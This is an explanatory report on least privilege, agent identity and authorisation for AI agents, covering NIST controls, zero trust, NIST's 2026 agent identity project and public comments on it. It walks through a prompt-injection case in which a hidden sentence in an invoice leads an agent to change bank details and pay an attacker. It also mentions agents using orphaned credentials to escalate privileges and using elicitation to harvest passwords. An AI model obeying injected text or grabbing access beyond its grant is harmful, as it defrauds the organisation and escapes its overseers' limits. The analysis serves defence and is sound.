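# Least Privilege and Identity for AI Agents Whose Actions Cannot Be Fully Predicted

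## Least privilege in federal guidance and why AI agents strain it

Least privilege is a rule of computer security under which a user or program gets only the access that its assigned task requires. A payroll clerk can open the salary records but not the company's source code. A backup program can read files but not delete them. Administrators follow the rule so that if the clerk makes a mistake, or a thief gets the clerk's password, the damage is limited to what the clerk's account can do.

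An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions with limited human supervision, using tools such as a mail account, a database, a payment system or a command line. Whoever deploys an agent has to give it access to its tools, and so has to apply least privilege to a program that chooses its own next step. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked how to do this when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Other systems also need to be able to tell which agent is acting, and the agent's actions have to be traceable to a decision that a person made.

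### The origin of the rule

In 1974 Jerome Saltzer described the security mechanisms of Multics, an early multi-user system, and listed five design principles he saw in it. A year later he and Michael Schroeder expanded the article into a tutorial, as *Security Design Principles* (2012) recounts. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder held that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. They reasoned that narrow privileges limit the damage from an accident or error and reduce the ways privileged programs can interfere with one another. Narrow privileges also leave an auditor fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

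Much of the vocabulary in the tutorial's glossary is still in use. A principal is the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and for that reason Saltzer and Schroeder also call it the "unit of accountability". Accountability matters for agents because, if an agent works under an employee's login, the system records the employee as the principal, whatever the agent did.

Two less familiar terms in the same glossary also fit agents fairly well. "Confinement" means letting a borrowed program use some data while ensuring that it cannot release that data. A "prescript" is a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which lets a person judge whether the access is necessary. Saltzer and Schroeder were thinking of people who shared a machine and ran each other's programs. An agent is similar to a borrowed program, except that reading its code does not reveal what it will do.

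### Control AC-6

US federal agencies select safeguards for their computer systems from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). In its fifth revision, least privilege is control AC-6, which limits users and "processes acting on behalf of users" to authorised accesses that are "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks".

That wording already covers AI agents, because a program that runs at an employee's request is a process acting on behalf of a user, whether a programmer or a language model determines its steps. The words "necessary" and "assigned" are harder to apply to agents, because NIST judges necessity against an assigned task and assumes that an administrator can tell from the task which accesses it needs. In its discussion of the control, NIST suggests that organisations consider creating additional processes, roles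 and accounts to reach least privilege. For agents, this would mean using several narrow ones in place of one broad one, which helps only as far as someone can say what each narrow agent will need.

AC-6 has ten enhancements, which are optional additions that make the base control more specific. NIST leaves blanks in many of them for each organisation to fill in with its own roles, functions or intervals.

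| Enhancement | What the organisation has to do |
|---|---|
| AC-6(1) | Name the people or roles who may reach security functions and security-relevant information |
| AC-6(2) | Make those people use an ordinary account for work that has nothing to do with security |
| AC-6(3) | Allow privileged commands over a network only for compelling operational needs, and document the reason |
| AC-6(4) | Provide separate processing domains, such as virtual machines, so that it can allot privileges more finely |
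| AC-6(5) | Restrict privileged accounts to specified personnel or roles |
| AC-6(6) | Prohibit privileged access by users from outside the organisation |
| AC-6(7) | Review privileges at a set frequency, and remove or reassign those without a current need |
| AC-6(8) | Prevent specified software from running at higher privilege than the user who runs it |
| AC-6(9) | Log the execution of privileged functions |
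| AC-6(10) | Prevent non-privileged users from executing privileged functions |

Most of these concern human administrators, but AC-6(8) bears most directly on agents. NIST explains that if a program has more privileges than the people who invoke it, those people may indirectly gain privileges that nobody assigned to them. An agent that runs on a powerful shared account indirectly gives such privileges to every employee who can type a request to it. AC-6(8) only keeps the agent from having more privileges than its user. The user's privileges cover a whole job, and the agent may be doing one small part of it.

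AC-6(7) has a different weakness, which is that periodic review is too slow for an agent whose needs can change between one instruction and the next. It is a sensible response to the changes NIST describes, where needs shift over time with an organisation's mission, technology and threats.

A federal system's baseline determines whether it has to meet AC-6. NIST sorts systems by how much harm a breach would do (low, moderate or high impact) and gives each level a baseline, or starting set of controls. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an online copy of the catalogue, marks AC-6 as part of the moderate and high baselines only. myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, another copy, lists eleven access controls in the low baseline, including account management and access enforcement but not least privilege. The owner of a low-impact system must therefore enforce whatever permissions exist,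 but the baseline does not require the owner to keep them to a minimum.

According to myctrl.tools, the two higher baselines also include AC-6(1), AC-6(2), and the enhancements on review, logging and privileged functions, AC-6(7), AC-6(9) and AC-6(10). It shows no baseline for AC-6(8), the enhancement closest to the agent problem, so an owner has to add it deliberately. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, fills in the blank in AC-6(8) on its *Access Control* page with any software except software that the provider has explicitly documented. The exception is wide, since a provider could presumably document an agent.

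Baselines are only a starting point. NIST's companion volume, SP 800-53B, lets organisations add or remove controls if they record a defensible reason. It also lists conditions that the baselines do not address, including insider threats, and advises organisations that face such conditions to add controls. An agent that does harm with valid credentials closely resembles an insider threat, even if it has no motive. On that reading, a moderate baseline was not meant to be sufficient for a system with agents in it. NIST is also drafting overlays that adapt the catalogue to AI systems.

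### Identity, authorisation and proof

An access decision has three parts that people tend to conflate in everyday speech. Identification attaches a name to whoever makes a request, such as an employee's username or an agent's serial number. Authentication proves that the requester is the one it claims to be, using a password, a certificate or a cryptographic key. Authorisation decides whether that requester may perform a given action on a given resource. An agent can be correctly identified and authenticated and still do something that nobody wanted.

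Administrators have two common ways of writing authorisation rules. Under role-based access control, they attach permissions to a role, such as "procurement officer", and everyone in the role gets all of them. This suits human staff because jobs change slowly, but it means each person holds the permissions for every task in the job at once. Under attribute-based access control, software grants or denies each request based on facts about the requester, the resource and the circumstances. For example, a rule might let a procurement officer create a payment only if the invoice has the status "approved" and the amount is under $10,000. Such a rule can be much narrower than a role, and the administrator need not list every case, though someone still has to think of the rule.

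Control AU-10 of the NIST catalogue addresses a separate question, which is who answers for an action afterwards. It covers non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that a party cannot credibly deny having taken or approved an action. The control applies to processes acting for a person as well as to the person. This is a higher standard than an ordinary log meets. A log entry shows that an account made a payment, but the person who made it can plausibly deny it if others know the password or an administrator can edit the log. A digital signature made with a key that only one person holds is much harder to deny.

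Duncan Greatwood, chief executive of the vendor Xage Security, argued in FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* that when an agent works through an employee's credentials, the log may not show whether the employee acted, the agent acted on the employee's behalf, or the agent took an unexpected route of its own. Greatwood has a commercial interest, but his point follows from the definition of a principal. If the agent has its own identity, the log shows which agent acted, but neither the log nor an agent's signature shows that a person approved that particular action.

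### Zero trust: deciding at each request

AC-6 states what permissions should look like but not when to check them. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, SP 800-207, is largely about that checking. It illustrates the older approach with an airport, where passengers pass one security checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area beyond it counts as trusted. NIST calls such an area an "implicit trust zone". Many corporate networks had one that covered the whole building, so an attacker who got past the firewall could move from machine to machine without another check. Zero trust shrinks the zone by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource.

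The mechanism has a decision point and an enforcement point. A request for access goes through these steps:

1. A subject (a person, a program or a device) asks for a resource, and the policy enforcement point, a gateway in front of the resource, intercepts the request.
2. The enforcement point forwards the request to the policy decision point, which has two components. One of them, the policy engine, allows or denies the request and logs the result.
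3. If the answer is yes, the other component, the policy administrator, generates any credential that the session needs and configures the enforcement point to open the connection.
4. The enforcement point monitors the connection and closes it when the session ends or when the policy engine withdraws its approval.

The enterprise grants access one session at a time, after evaluating trust in the requester. NIST allows that evaluation to have happened "sometime recently" rather than immediately before access. Approval for one resource does not carry over to another. The policy is dynamic and in effect attribute-based. The policy engine can use the account's identity, the device's software version, the time, the location, reported attacks, and deviations from the subject's usual behaviour. NIST later worked with 24 collaborators to build example architectures of this kind, and presents the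 resulting guide as advice with no statutory authority.

For agents, this improves on a fixed list of permissions because it replaces standing access, which stays in force even when no task is under way, with sessions that expire. More important, the access decision is made outside the agent, so even when the language model reasons badly, its request must still pass a gateway that the model does not control.

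However, the policy engine can only apply rules that someone has supplied, and SP 800-207 tells organisations to base these access rules on defined mission roles and needs. It says an enterprise could build a zero trust network from scratch, assuming it knows which applications and workflows it wants to use. If that knowledge is incomplete, NIST expects the engine to deny requests for lack of information, causing a business process to fail.

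The document's closest guidance on unpredictable work covers developers and system administrators. NIST recommends giving them enough flexibility to do their jobs, while the enterprise uses logs and audits to identify patterns in their access. Combining broad permission with close monitoring seems reasonable for a small group of vetted people who act at human speed, but an agent can do a great deal before anyone reads the log.

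### Excess and shortfall

A little set notation makes the difficulty precise. Let G be the set of permissions that an administrator grants for a task, and let N be the set that the task turns out to need. Two things can go wrong:

- Excess is what lies in G but not in N, written G \ N. These are permissions that the task does not use and that an error or an attacker could.
- Shortfall is what lies in N but not in G, written N \ G. These are permissions whose absence makes the work fail.

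Least privilege means that the permissions granted to an agent (G) are exactly those its task needs (N), with no excess or shortfall. To reach G = N, an administrator removes from G every permission outside N and adds every permission in N that G lacks. Both steps assume that the administrator knows N before the task begins. Otherwise, removing a permission may reduce excess or create a shortfall, and the administrator can't tell which until the agent tries to use it.

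In a constructed example with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, Maria, a procurement officer, asks an agent to pay this week's approved invoices. The agent's account in the finance system could perform 40 operations, and any one task ordinarily needs 5 of them. To pay invoices, the agent needs to list the approved invoices, open an invoice, look up the supplier, create a payment and mark the invoice as paid. On other days, Maria has the agent register new suppliers, correct bank details and prepare monthly reports. All its tasks together use 24 of the 40 operations.

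| What the administrator grants | Size of G | Excess | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the account could do | 40 | 35 | 0 |
| Everything that any of the agent's tasks uses | 24 | 19 | 0 |
| A predicted 5, all correct | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A predicted 5, when the task needs those and a sixth | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| A predicted 5, when the task needs 4 of those and 1 other | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Role-based access grants the agent the 24 permissions rather than all 40, but during any one task the agent still holds 19 that it does not need, nearly four-fifths of the grant. For example, while paying invoices it can also change a supplier's bank details.

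Granting only the 5 predicted operations removes that excess, and works until an invoice refers to a credit note. To find out how much Maria's organisation owes, the agent has to read the credit-note records, a sixth operation that nobody predicted, and the finance system denies the request. The agent may then leave the invoice unpaid, or pay the full amount and ignore the credit. After a few such episodes, the administrator would probably widen the grant, most easily to 24 or 40 operations.

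An ordinary payment script does not have this problem. Suppose a script takes each approved invoice, looks up the supplier, creates a payment and marks the invoice as paid. It makes the same few kinds of call whether there are three invoices or three hundred, so anyone who can read the code can list the permissions it needs before the first run. If the script has branches, some permissions may go unused on a given day, but the code still limits which ones it could need. If the programmer forgot about credit notes, the script will pay the wrong amount, but it will not request access to the credit-note records.

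The agent's code sets no such limit on its list. If the agent uses permission n₁ at its first step, n₂ at its second, and so on to its last step m, then N = {n₁, n₂, …, nₘ}. The agent chooses each step after reading the result of the one before. Booth and colleagues show the same cycle, in which an agent may fetch tools and resources for its model many times during one job. N therefore depends on Maria's instruction, the model's choices and the contents of the invoices, and is complete only when the task is over.

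Zero trust avoids the need to predict all of N in advance if the policy engine can judge each request as it arrives. But the engine then has to decide whether the task needs this permission at this moment, and the agent's request is poor evidence of that. An agent that has misunderstood its task, or has come under someone else's influence, sends its request in the same form and with the same credentials as an agent that has not. The evidence has to come instead from a rule written beforehand, a record such as the list of approved invoices, or a person. The prescript of 1975, with its pause for human judgement, relies on a person.

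### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Outsiders can realistically influence an agent through prompt injection. They hide instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows those instructions as if its user had given them. This works because a language model receives Maria's request and the text of an invoice as one run of text. Developers can label the parts, but the model cannot reliably treat the request only as an instruction and the invoice only as data.

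Suppose one of the week's invoices includes a sentence in tiny, pale type saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the payer must update the supplier's record before paying. A careful employee who noticed it would phone the supplier. The payment script would ignore it, because the script reads only the invoice number and amount and cannot act on written instructions. The agent may comply. If it does, and it holds the 24 permissions, it changes the bank details and then creates the payment, which goes to whoever wrote the sentence. Every check succeeds, because the agent is correctly identified and its account has permission for both operations, and the log records both accurately.

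Security specialists call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that someone tricks it into using legitimate authority that they themselves lack. Norm Hardy described the pattern in 1988 with the case of a compiler that had permission to write in a protected directory, which also held the system's billing file. A user named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote a file that the user could not have changed directly.

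Conventional programs can therefore be confused deputies too, and programmers have spent decades fixing particular vulnerabilities of this type. AI agents are far more exposed, because almost any text they read could be used to misdirect them. NIST SP 800-207 describes the danger, without using the term "confused deputy", in a passage on software agents that help administer a network. An attacker who can interact with such an agent might trick it into performing a task that the attacker has no privilege to perform. The document adds that a software agent may face weaker authentication requirements than a human, such as a single key instead of several proofs of identity, and it treats the authentication of these components as an open issue.

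The same passage warns that an attacker might steal the agent's credentials and impersonate it. This attack is easy to confuse with the sentence planted in the invoice, but the two call for different remedies. Stronger authentication and shorter-lived credentials help against theft. Whoever wrote the sentence in the invoice doesn't need the credentials. The real agent presents them itself, so better authentication won't expose the fraud.

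Granting fewer permissions does help, because an injected instruction can achieve only what G allows, and any excess lets an attacker do more. If the agent holds only the 5 predicted permissions, the finance system blocks the change to the bank details. This is a strong reason to tolerate some shortfall where the 19 surplus permissions include dangerous ones, since Maria can fix an unpaid invoice the next day, but a payment to a criminal may never be recovered.

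Even if G matched N exactly, Maria would not be fully protected. One of the 5 necessary operations is creating a payment. If that operation accepts any account number, the hidden sentence can give a different account for this one invoice without mentioning the supplier's record. The agent then misuses a permission the task requires, even though it has no excess permissions. NIST covers the abuse of authorised privileges in a separate control, AC-5 on separation of duties, which tells organisations to divide functions among different people or roles. In Maria's case, the agent might prepare payments while someone else releases them.

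The administrator could also define the permissions more finely. Instead of "create a payment", the grant might be "create a payment of $4,200 to the account on file for supplier 118". A payment to another account is then outside N, and the finance system can refuse it. Finer permissions make the list longer and give the administrator more to predict. This is manageable for approved invoices, because the organisation's records already contain the amounts and accounts before the agent opens any documents. If Maria had asked the agent to sort out a dispute with a supplier, no record would contain the right values, and someone would have to supply them during the work. And if supplier 118 is a fraud whose invoice a colleague approved by mistake, the agent will still pay it the $4,200, because the grant permits that payment.

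## NIST's agent identity project, February to November 2026

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST, builds example security systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for re-creating them. Booth and colleagues released their concept paper on 5 February 2026 to find out whether the centre should build an example system for agent identity and authorisation, and what it should contain. Two posts on NIST's security blog followed. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), published on 27 August, criticised five common ways of deploying agents. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, set out principles for designing better systems.

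None of these documents is binding. The concept paper is a draft, and Booth and colleagues leave each organisation to assess its own risks before adopting any security measure. A federal agency that deploys an agent must still meet the controls in its baseline, including AC-6 at moderate and high impact, but it need not follow the NCCoE's advice on how to do so.

NIST now writes "SI agent" instead of "AI agent" because a September 2026 executive order required federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence", according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

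### The concept paper

The project concerns software that takes instructions, gathers and processes additional information in response, and may then act. Booth and colleagues exclude language models that rely only on their training. They also exclude retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents to improve an answer.

Booth and colleagues limit the first phase to agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation has more control over the agents and can see what they do. Agents from untrusted outsiders are out of scope, and agents that serve the public or private individuals may be added later. Maria's invoice agent would be in scope, but an agent that a supplier sends to chase a late payment would not. The supplier's invoice with the hidden sentence is still in scope, because they ask what controls prevent prompt injection and what can limit the damage after it succeeds.

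Booth and colleagues suggest three uses of agents that the centre might demonstrate: helping staff with everyday work such as managing calendars and writing policy documents, analysing security data and acting on it, and developing and deploying software. They expect a higher risk from the security agents because those agents read sensitive data.

The paper asks about two dozen questions, and several others concern the same difficulty as the one about least privilege and unpredictable actions. Booth and colleagues ask, for instance, whether authorisation policies can change while an agent works, such as when it gains access to a new tool. They are also concerned about what happens when an agent combines data. Maria may be entitled to open each supplier's invoices, but the agent could use them to compile a table of what every supplier charges in seconds, and that table might be for her director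 only. No single permission in G covers the table, because it doesn't exist until the agent compiles it.

Booth and colleagues also ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions and keep a tamper-proof log of it. A stated intent would help a policy engine, which otherwise receives a request to change bank details with no reason attached. But that statement is just more text from the agent's language model. After reading the hidden sentence, Maria's agent might accurately report that it intends to update the supplier's record before paying. Logging that statement would help an investigator later, but it is poor evidence that the change was part of Maria's task.

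Booth and colleagues' remaining authorisation questions are how to handle an agent that acts "on behalf of" someone, and how to bind its identity to a human identity so that a person can authorise actions along the way. Under auditing, they ask how to bind an agent's actions back to a human authorisation. This is a separate problem from binding identities, because linking the agent to Maria does not prove that she approved a payment.

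The paper lists six standards that the project might use:

| Standard | What it does |
|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Gives models a consistent way to find and use outside tools and data |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Issues tokens that show a service what a program may do |
| OpenID Connect | Adds information about who has authenticated and what they consented to |
| SPIFFE and its implementation, SPIRE | Issue cryptographic identities to running programs |
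| System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) | Creates, updates and removes identities across many systems |
| Next Generation Access Control (NGAC) | Expresses attribute-based access rules in a single graph |

Most of these standards identify who is making a request or convey a permission that someone has already granted. NGAC comes closest to handling needs that aren't known in advance because its rules can change in response to events, which is partly why Booth and colleagues consider it suitable for agents. But someone still has to write the rule that connects the event to the new permission.

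One of the project's areas of interest, tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from, is not really about identity. Booth and colleagues want access decisions to take the source into account. With that information, a policy engine could treat a payment differently if the account number came from a stranger's invoice rather than the organisation's own records.

### More than 600 responses

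The comment period ran until 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk scheduled for 10 November, reports more than 600 formal responses. According to the project's home page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE has published a summary of the comments on an online resource hub and now reviews further feedback on a rolling basis. The page still describes the project as potential and lists a draft project description among the future steps.

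NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation separately sought comments on the security of agents in general. AI 800-5, NIST's summary of those comments, reports wide agreement that agents present new threats and that established security principles remain relevant but need adapting. Respondents to the concept paper disagree about how much adapting is necessary.

SpruceID, a company that sells digital identity software, gives a detailed answer on least privilege in its *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026). Booth and colleagues had asked whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or should change with the task. SpruceID would give each agent a long-lived identity that names the organisation that owns it, the hardware and software it runs on, and the chain of delegation back to a legally responsible person. The agent's permissions, which SpruceID calls capabilities, would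 last only for a task or a session. An auditor could then follow one agent over months even though its permissions change from hour to hour.

SpruceID concedes that least privilege is hard to establish when an agent solves problems in unpredictable ways. It proposes writing permissions in a policy language such as Cedar, which software can analyse mathematically. For Maria's agent, the software might prove that no combination of rules allows a payment to an account missing from the supplier records, whatever the agent has read. This places a proven upper limit on G, the permissions granted, without trying to predict N, the permissions the task will need. It seems an improvement on a long list of permissions that nobody has checked for unexpected combinations. But the proof covers only what the agent cannot do, so the administrator still has to work out whether the task will need to read a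 credit note.

For that case, SpruceID proposes an escalation request. The agent asks for the missing capability, and either a person or another agent that a person has authorised to judge such requests decides. Each request has to make sense on its own, so that someone who has not followed the work can review it later. A human approver is slow, but an attacker may be able to influence an approving agent, a weakness that SpruceID does not discuss. If the approving agent is also a language model, text that the first agent wrote after opening a doctored invoice could influence it too.

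Project Navi, a company that responded on software development agents, proposed dividing the work among three containers, which are isolated environments for running programs. One holds the untrusted agent, another a hardened broker, and the third a runner with the actual privileges. The proposal also includes "capability leases" and a procedure for obtaining a person's informed consent. Like zero trust, the design separates the part of the system that reasons about the task from the part that has the power to act.

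### Five bad practices

In NIST's *Back to the Future*, Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo discuss topics raised in the public comments and in NIST's meetings with people who build and use agents. They consider many of the problems decades old. Organisations under pressure to show results from AI have returned to habits that security staff had been trying to eliminate, and agents make the consequences of those habits worse.

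Credential sharing is the simplest of the five. People give an agent their own username and password, so a service cannot tell the agent from the person. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. Enterprises can do much of this with SPIFFE and OAuth. Consumer agents are harder because a shop has little or no control over a customer's agent and may mistake it for the customer. Standards bodies have only begun to work on this, and Fisher and Galluzzo expect people to keep sharing credentials unless the secure method is also easy.

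Fisher and Galluzzo next criticise static and long-lived credentials. Developers often give an agent an API key, a fixed code that gives access to a service, or a bearer token, and both work for whoever holds them. Agents carry these credentials across networks and tools, and people leave them in configuration files and logs where others can find them. NIST recommends short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, each valid only for a particular service. Protocols that make the sender prove it holds a cryptographic key add further protection, because a stolen token is then useless by itself. Many agents exist only for the length of a job, and Fisher and Galluzzo note that not every organisation realises the credentials should expire with them.

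The passage on broad access comes closest to the question NIST asked in February. Agents work from general instructions and may try several paths to a goal, including ones nobody expected. An agent with broad access might delete a whole dataset or codebase on the way. NIST adds that an agent with strictly limited authorisation may still exploit a vulnerability, or find an orphaned credential (one that someone has left behind) and use it to gain more privileges.

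This complicates the earlier account of excess and shortfall, which treated G as something the administrator controls. If Maria's agent finds an old administrator password in a shared folder, it can use permissions that aren't on the administrator's list. Cutting that list from 24 permissions to 5 would not change what the password gives access to. Least privilege for an agent therefore depends on whether any system it can reach has credentials left exposed, which is presumably why NIST pairs its advice on narrow authorisation with advice on managing credentials across the enterprise.

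For narrow authorisation, Fisher and Galluzzo point to newer specifications. Rich Authorization Requests let a program ask for more precise permissions than the fixed scopes in an ordinary token. Transaction Tokens carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents, so that authority shrinks at each step. AuthZEN gives programs a standard way to query an external policy engine. With these tools, an administrator could write a grant as narrow as the $4,200 payment to supplier 118. The administrator still has to know which grant is right, and the post's only advice on that is to align permissions with business value and risk tolerance.

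NIST also objects to running agents on a user's computer under the user's local account, which many developers find convenient. The agent can then do nearly everything the user can, and its actions look like the user's. NIST accepts that people will keep running agents locally, and recommends surrounding them with software that restricts them or confining them to a sandbox, a closed environment where an agent can run commands without access to the rest of the machine.

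Finally, Fisher and Galluzzo warn against relying too heavily on human approval, which the concept paper had treated mainly as something to support. They compare the problem with an attack in which criminals send someone login prompts until the person accepts one to make them stop. Users whose agents ask for permission too often may learn to click "allow" without reading, and the record of their approval is then weak evidence that they made a decision. Fisher and Galluzzo also warn about elicitation, an MCP feature that lets an agent ask its user for more information. It is useful for clarifying a task, but an agent can also use it to request a password and then impersonate the user.

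NIST mentions "flight plans", sets of agent actions approved in advance, as one remedy for approval fatigue. Maria might approve the week's payments once instead of forty times. This suits work that can be planned, but if the agent comes across a credit note, it needs to depart from the plan, and someone has to decide whether to allow that.

### The ten tenets

Booth wrote the October post with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. The ten tenets are design principles for systems that manage agents' identities. The concept paper had limited the first phase to enterprise agents, but the tenets also cover consumer agents. Biometric Update summarises the tenets by theme rather than one by one, and the table applies that summary to Maria's agent.

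| What the tenets ask for | In Maria's case | When the agent's needs are unknown |
|---|---|---|
| An accountable identity for each agent, distinct from the people and systems it works for | The finance system records the agent as the one that created a payment | Does not restrict the agent, but shows afterwards which agent acted |
| A link back to whoever launched the agent | The record leads to Maria | Shows who started the work, though not whether she approved each step |
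| Access that is minimal, temporary and revocable | The agent can create payments during Friday's run, and an administrator can stop it | Shortens the life of any excess permission, but someone must still choose the permissions |
| Human involvement when the stakes rise | Maria confirms any change to bank details | Can cover a need that nobody predicted, if the system recognises it as serious |
| Separation between what the agent may do and what it decides to try | The payment rules sit in software outside the model | Keeps an unexpected attempt within fixed limits |
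| A tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter | An auditor can trust the log of Friday's payments | Helps an investigator reconstruct what the agent did |

Separating permission from decision is the idea most directly relevant to unpredictable actions. As in zero trust, software outside the model decides whether to allow access, so an administrator who can't predict the agent's behaviour may still be able to specify which outcomes are unacceptable.

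According to Biometric Update, NIST considers guardrails insufficient on their own and intends the tenets to work in combination. Stopping a confused deputy requires all four of delegation, least privilege, separation of policy and deterministic access decisions. In the case of the doctored invoice, delegation lets the finance system see that the agent is working for Maria, but she is allowed to change bank details, so delegation alone would not block the fraud. Least privilege removes that permission for the payment run. Separation keeps the rule outside the model, where the hidden sentence can't alter it. Determinism means that the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same answer, so an attacker gains nothing by making the model more persuasive.

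Human involvement offers another way to deal with unknown needs. Organisations are to apply the tenets according to the risk of an agent's transactions, its environment, and the data and tools it can use. An administrator might therefore let Maria's agent read the unexpected credit note without approval, since a mistaken read within the finance system does little harm, but still require Maria's approval for new bank details. The administrator would judge how much damage an unnecessary permission could do, rather than predict exactly what the task needs. The damage is often easier to judge, although risk can build up from steps that each look harmless, as with the table of supplier prices.

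NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, and Biometric Update describes closing the gap as the project's job.

### Whether existing standards are enough

Some specialists think organisations' existing identity systems will work for agents if people apply and extend them properly. Kalyanasundaram (2026), in a position paper separate from the NIST consultation, argued for treating agents as principals in their own right and for building on existing identity standards instead of inventing special infrastructure. He pointed out that identity specialists have spent twenty years hardening the methods for delegating access and sharing identities between organisations. A reader from the vendor Atsign, commenting under NIST's August post, agreed that the problems were old but doubted that guidance would solve them. The reader thought people adopt bad practices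 because they are the quickest way to get an agent working, so the safe method has to become the easiest.

Aegis Labs (2026), in a response to the concept paper, argued that systems designed for people and conventional service accounts do not extend cleanly to agents. It proposed treating agents as a third class with its own authorisation model. SpruceID accepts OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and SCIM as foundations, but says they do not fully handle permissions that move between organisations, chains of delegation, or credentials that a service can check offline. SpruceID sells a technology that it says would fill these gaps.

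NIST is nearer to the first camp, since Fisher and Galluzzo call established standards the foundation for future protocols, but they also say those standards will have to evolve, and the October admission goes further. The two camps may be closer than they sound, because "extending" OAuth can mean adding a great deal to it. They differ more over agents that cross organisational boundaries. A reader from the company Hushmesh argued that anyone who accepts another organisation's agent also has to trust that organisation's operators, key management and policy systems, and that these dependencies accumulate as agents work together. NIST has mostly postponed this problem by leaving untrusted external agents out of the project's initial work.

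Another reader of the August post raised a more serious objection, which would remain even if every standard worked as intended. The reader observed that an organisation grants authority at one moment, but the agent's work keeps changing afterwards. The agent may switch tools, bring in a second agent or find another route to the same goal. Suppose Maria's agent asks a colleague's agent to find a missing credit note, and the second agent emails the supplier to request a copy. Both agents have valid identities and the second is allowed to send email, but nobody has checked whether Maria's request covered contacting the supplier.

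The password-manager company 1Password similarly wrote that authentication and authorisation have to adapt in real time as an agent's behaviour changes. Transaction Tokens are NIST's most relevant answer, because they preserve the terms of the original authorisation along the chain and narrow them at each handover, which prevents authority from growing as agents pass it on. If Maria's instruction travels with the request as "read credit notes for supplier 118", the second agent's email program can refuse to send. The tokens work less well if the original authorisation was vague, and Fisher and Galluzzo themselves describe agents as working from broad, high-level instructions.

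In another comment, David Forbes of Block Vector Technologies proposed that a system should refuse to take any consequential action until it has established authority for that specific action. This would close the gap, but it would also cause shortfall whenever the agent met something new. The reader who raised the objection had already noted that asking a person to approve every change is not a solution, and NIST makes the same argument about approval fatigue.

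Another reader argued that permissions control what an agent can reach but not how it uses that access. Narrower permissions solve part of this problem, for example by having the finance system accept payments only to the account on file. But some conduct is hard to control this way, such as whether the agent is honest in its letters to suppliers.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) proposed requiring a certificate of safe behaviour for authorisation in sensitive settings, and linking the certificate to insurance. This would give an organisation some evidence of an agent's conduct before granting it access. However, a certificate describes how an agent behaved in testing, and an agent whose actions are hard to predict may behave differently at work. Neither the August post nor Biometric Update's account of the tenets includes such a certificate.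 NIST's measures on conduct are mainly to confine the agent, involve a person when the stakes are high and keep a reliable record. These measures can reduce the harm from a permitted but mistaken action, but they would not stop an action that nobody recognised as risky.

### The planned demonstrations

In September the NCCoE outlined a demonstration of agent identity, authentication and authorisation in a DevSecOps environment, according to Greatwood in FedScoop. DevSecOps includes security checks at every stage of software production, from design to operation. In GovCIO Media's *NIST Explores AI’s Role in DevSecOps*, NIST computer scientist Michael Ogata discussed how organisations can give agents identities and credentials, authorise their actions, and keep those actions traceable to accountable people.

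The centre already has a DevSecOps project with companies such as Google, Microsoft and GitLab. NIST's *DevSecOps Practices* (2026), a draft open for comment from 24 September to 9 November, describes the centre's plan to enforce least privilege dynamically through zero trust, starting with cloud-based development of closed-source software. The draft's executive summary presents AI as a way to automate builds and deployment, and does not mention agent identities. The agent demonstration would therefore add a new kind of principal to an environment the centre has so far described in terms of people and conventional tools.

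Biometric Update reports that the tenets will guide demonstrations in enterprise and consumer settings. At the end of the project, the NCCoE is to publish an SP 1800 practice guide with example architectures, details of how it built them and the lessons it learned. The concept paper sets no date for the guide, but Booth and colleagues intend to release material in stages during the project.

SpruceID asked the centre to compare ordinary OAuth delegation with credentials that carry an agent's permissions from one organisation to another, and to measure the security and running costs of each. The comparison would produce evidence on whether existing standards suffice, but its value for the least-privilege question would depend on the tasks. If the agents only perform tasks that the engineers have rehearsed, the engineers will know N in advance and can grant exactly that. A harder test would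 use tasks that take an unexpected turn, as Maria's did with the credit note, and measure how often the system blocks a step the task needed or allows one it did not need.

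## The joint agentic AI guidance of May 2026 and NIST's control overlays

A month after comments closed on NIST's concept paper, six cyber security agencies published guidance that organisations could apply at once. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April and CISA (2026) followed on 1 May.

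ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access. Maria's invoice agent pays out money, so its work would probably not count as low-risk. This advice is somewhat at odds with the rest of the document. The agencies wrote the document partly for critical infrastructure and defence, where they say agents already support mission-critical work, and many of their recommendations concern high-impact actions that an organisation following the opening advice would rarely let an agent take. The agencies seem to expect that some readers will use agents for riskier tasks than they recommend.

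### Limits on resources, operations and time

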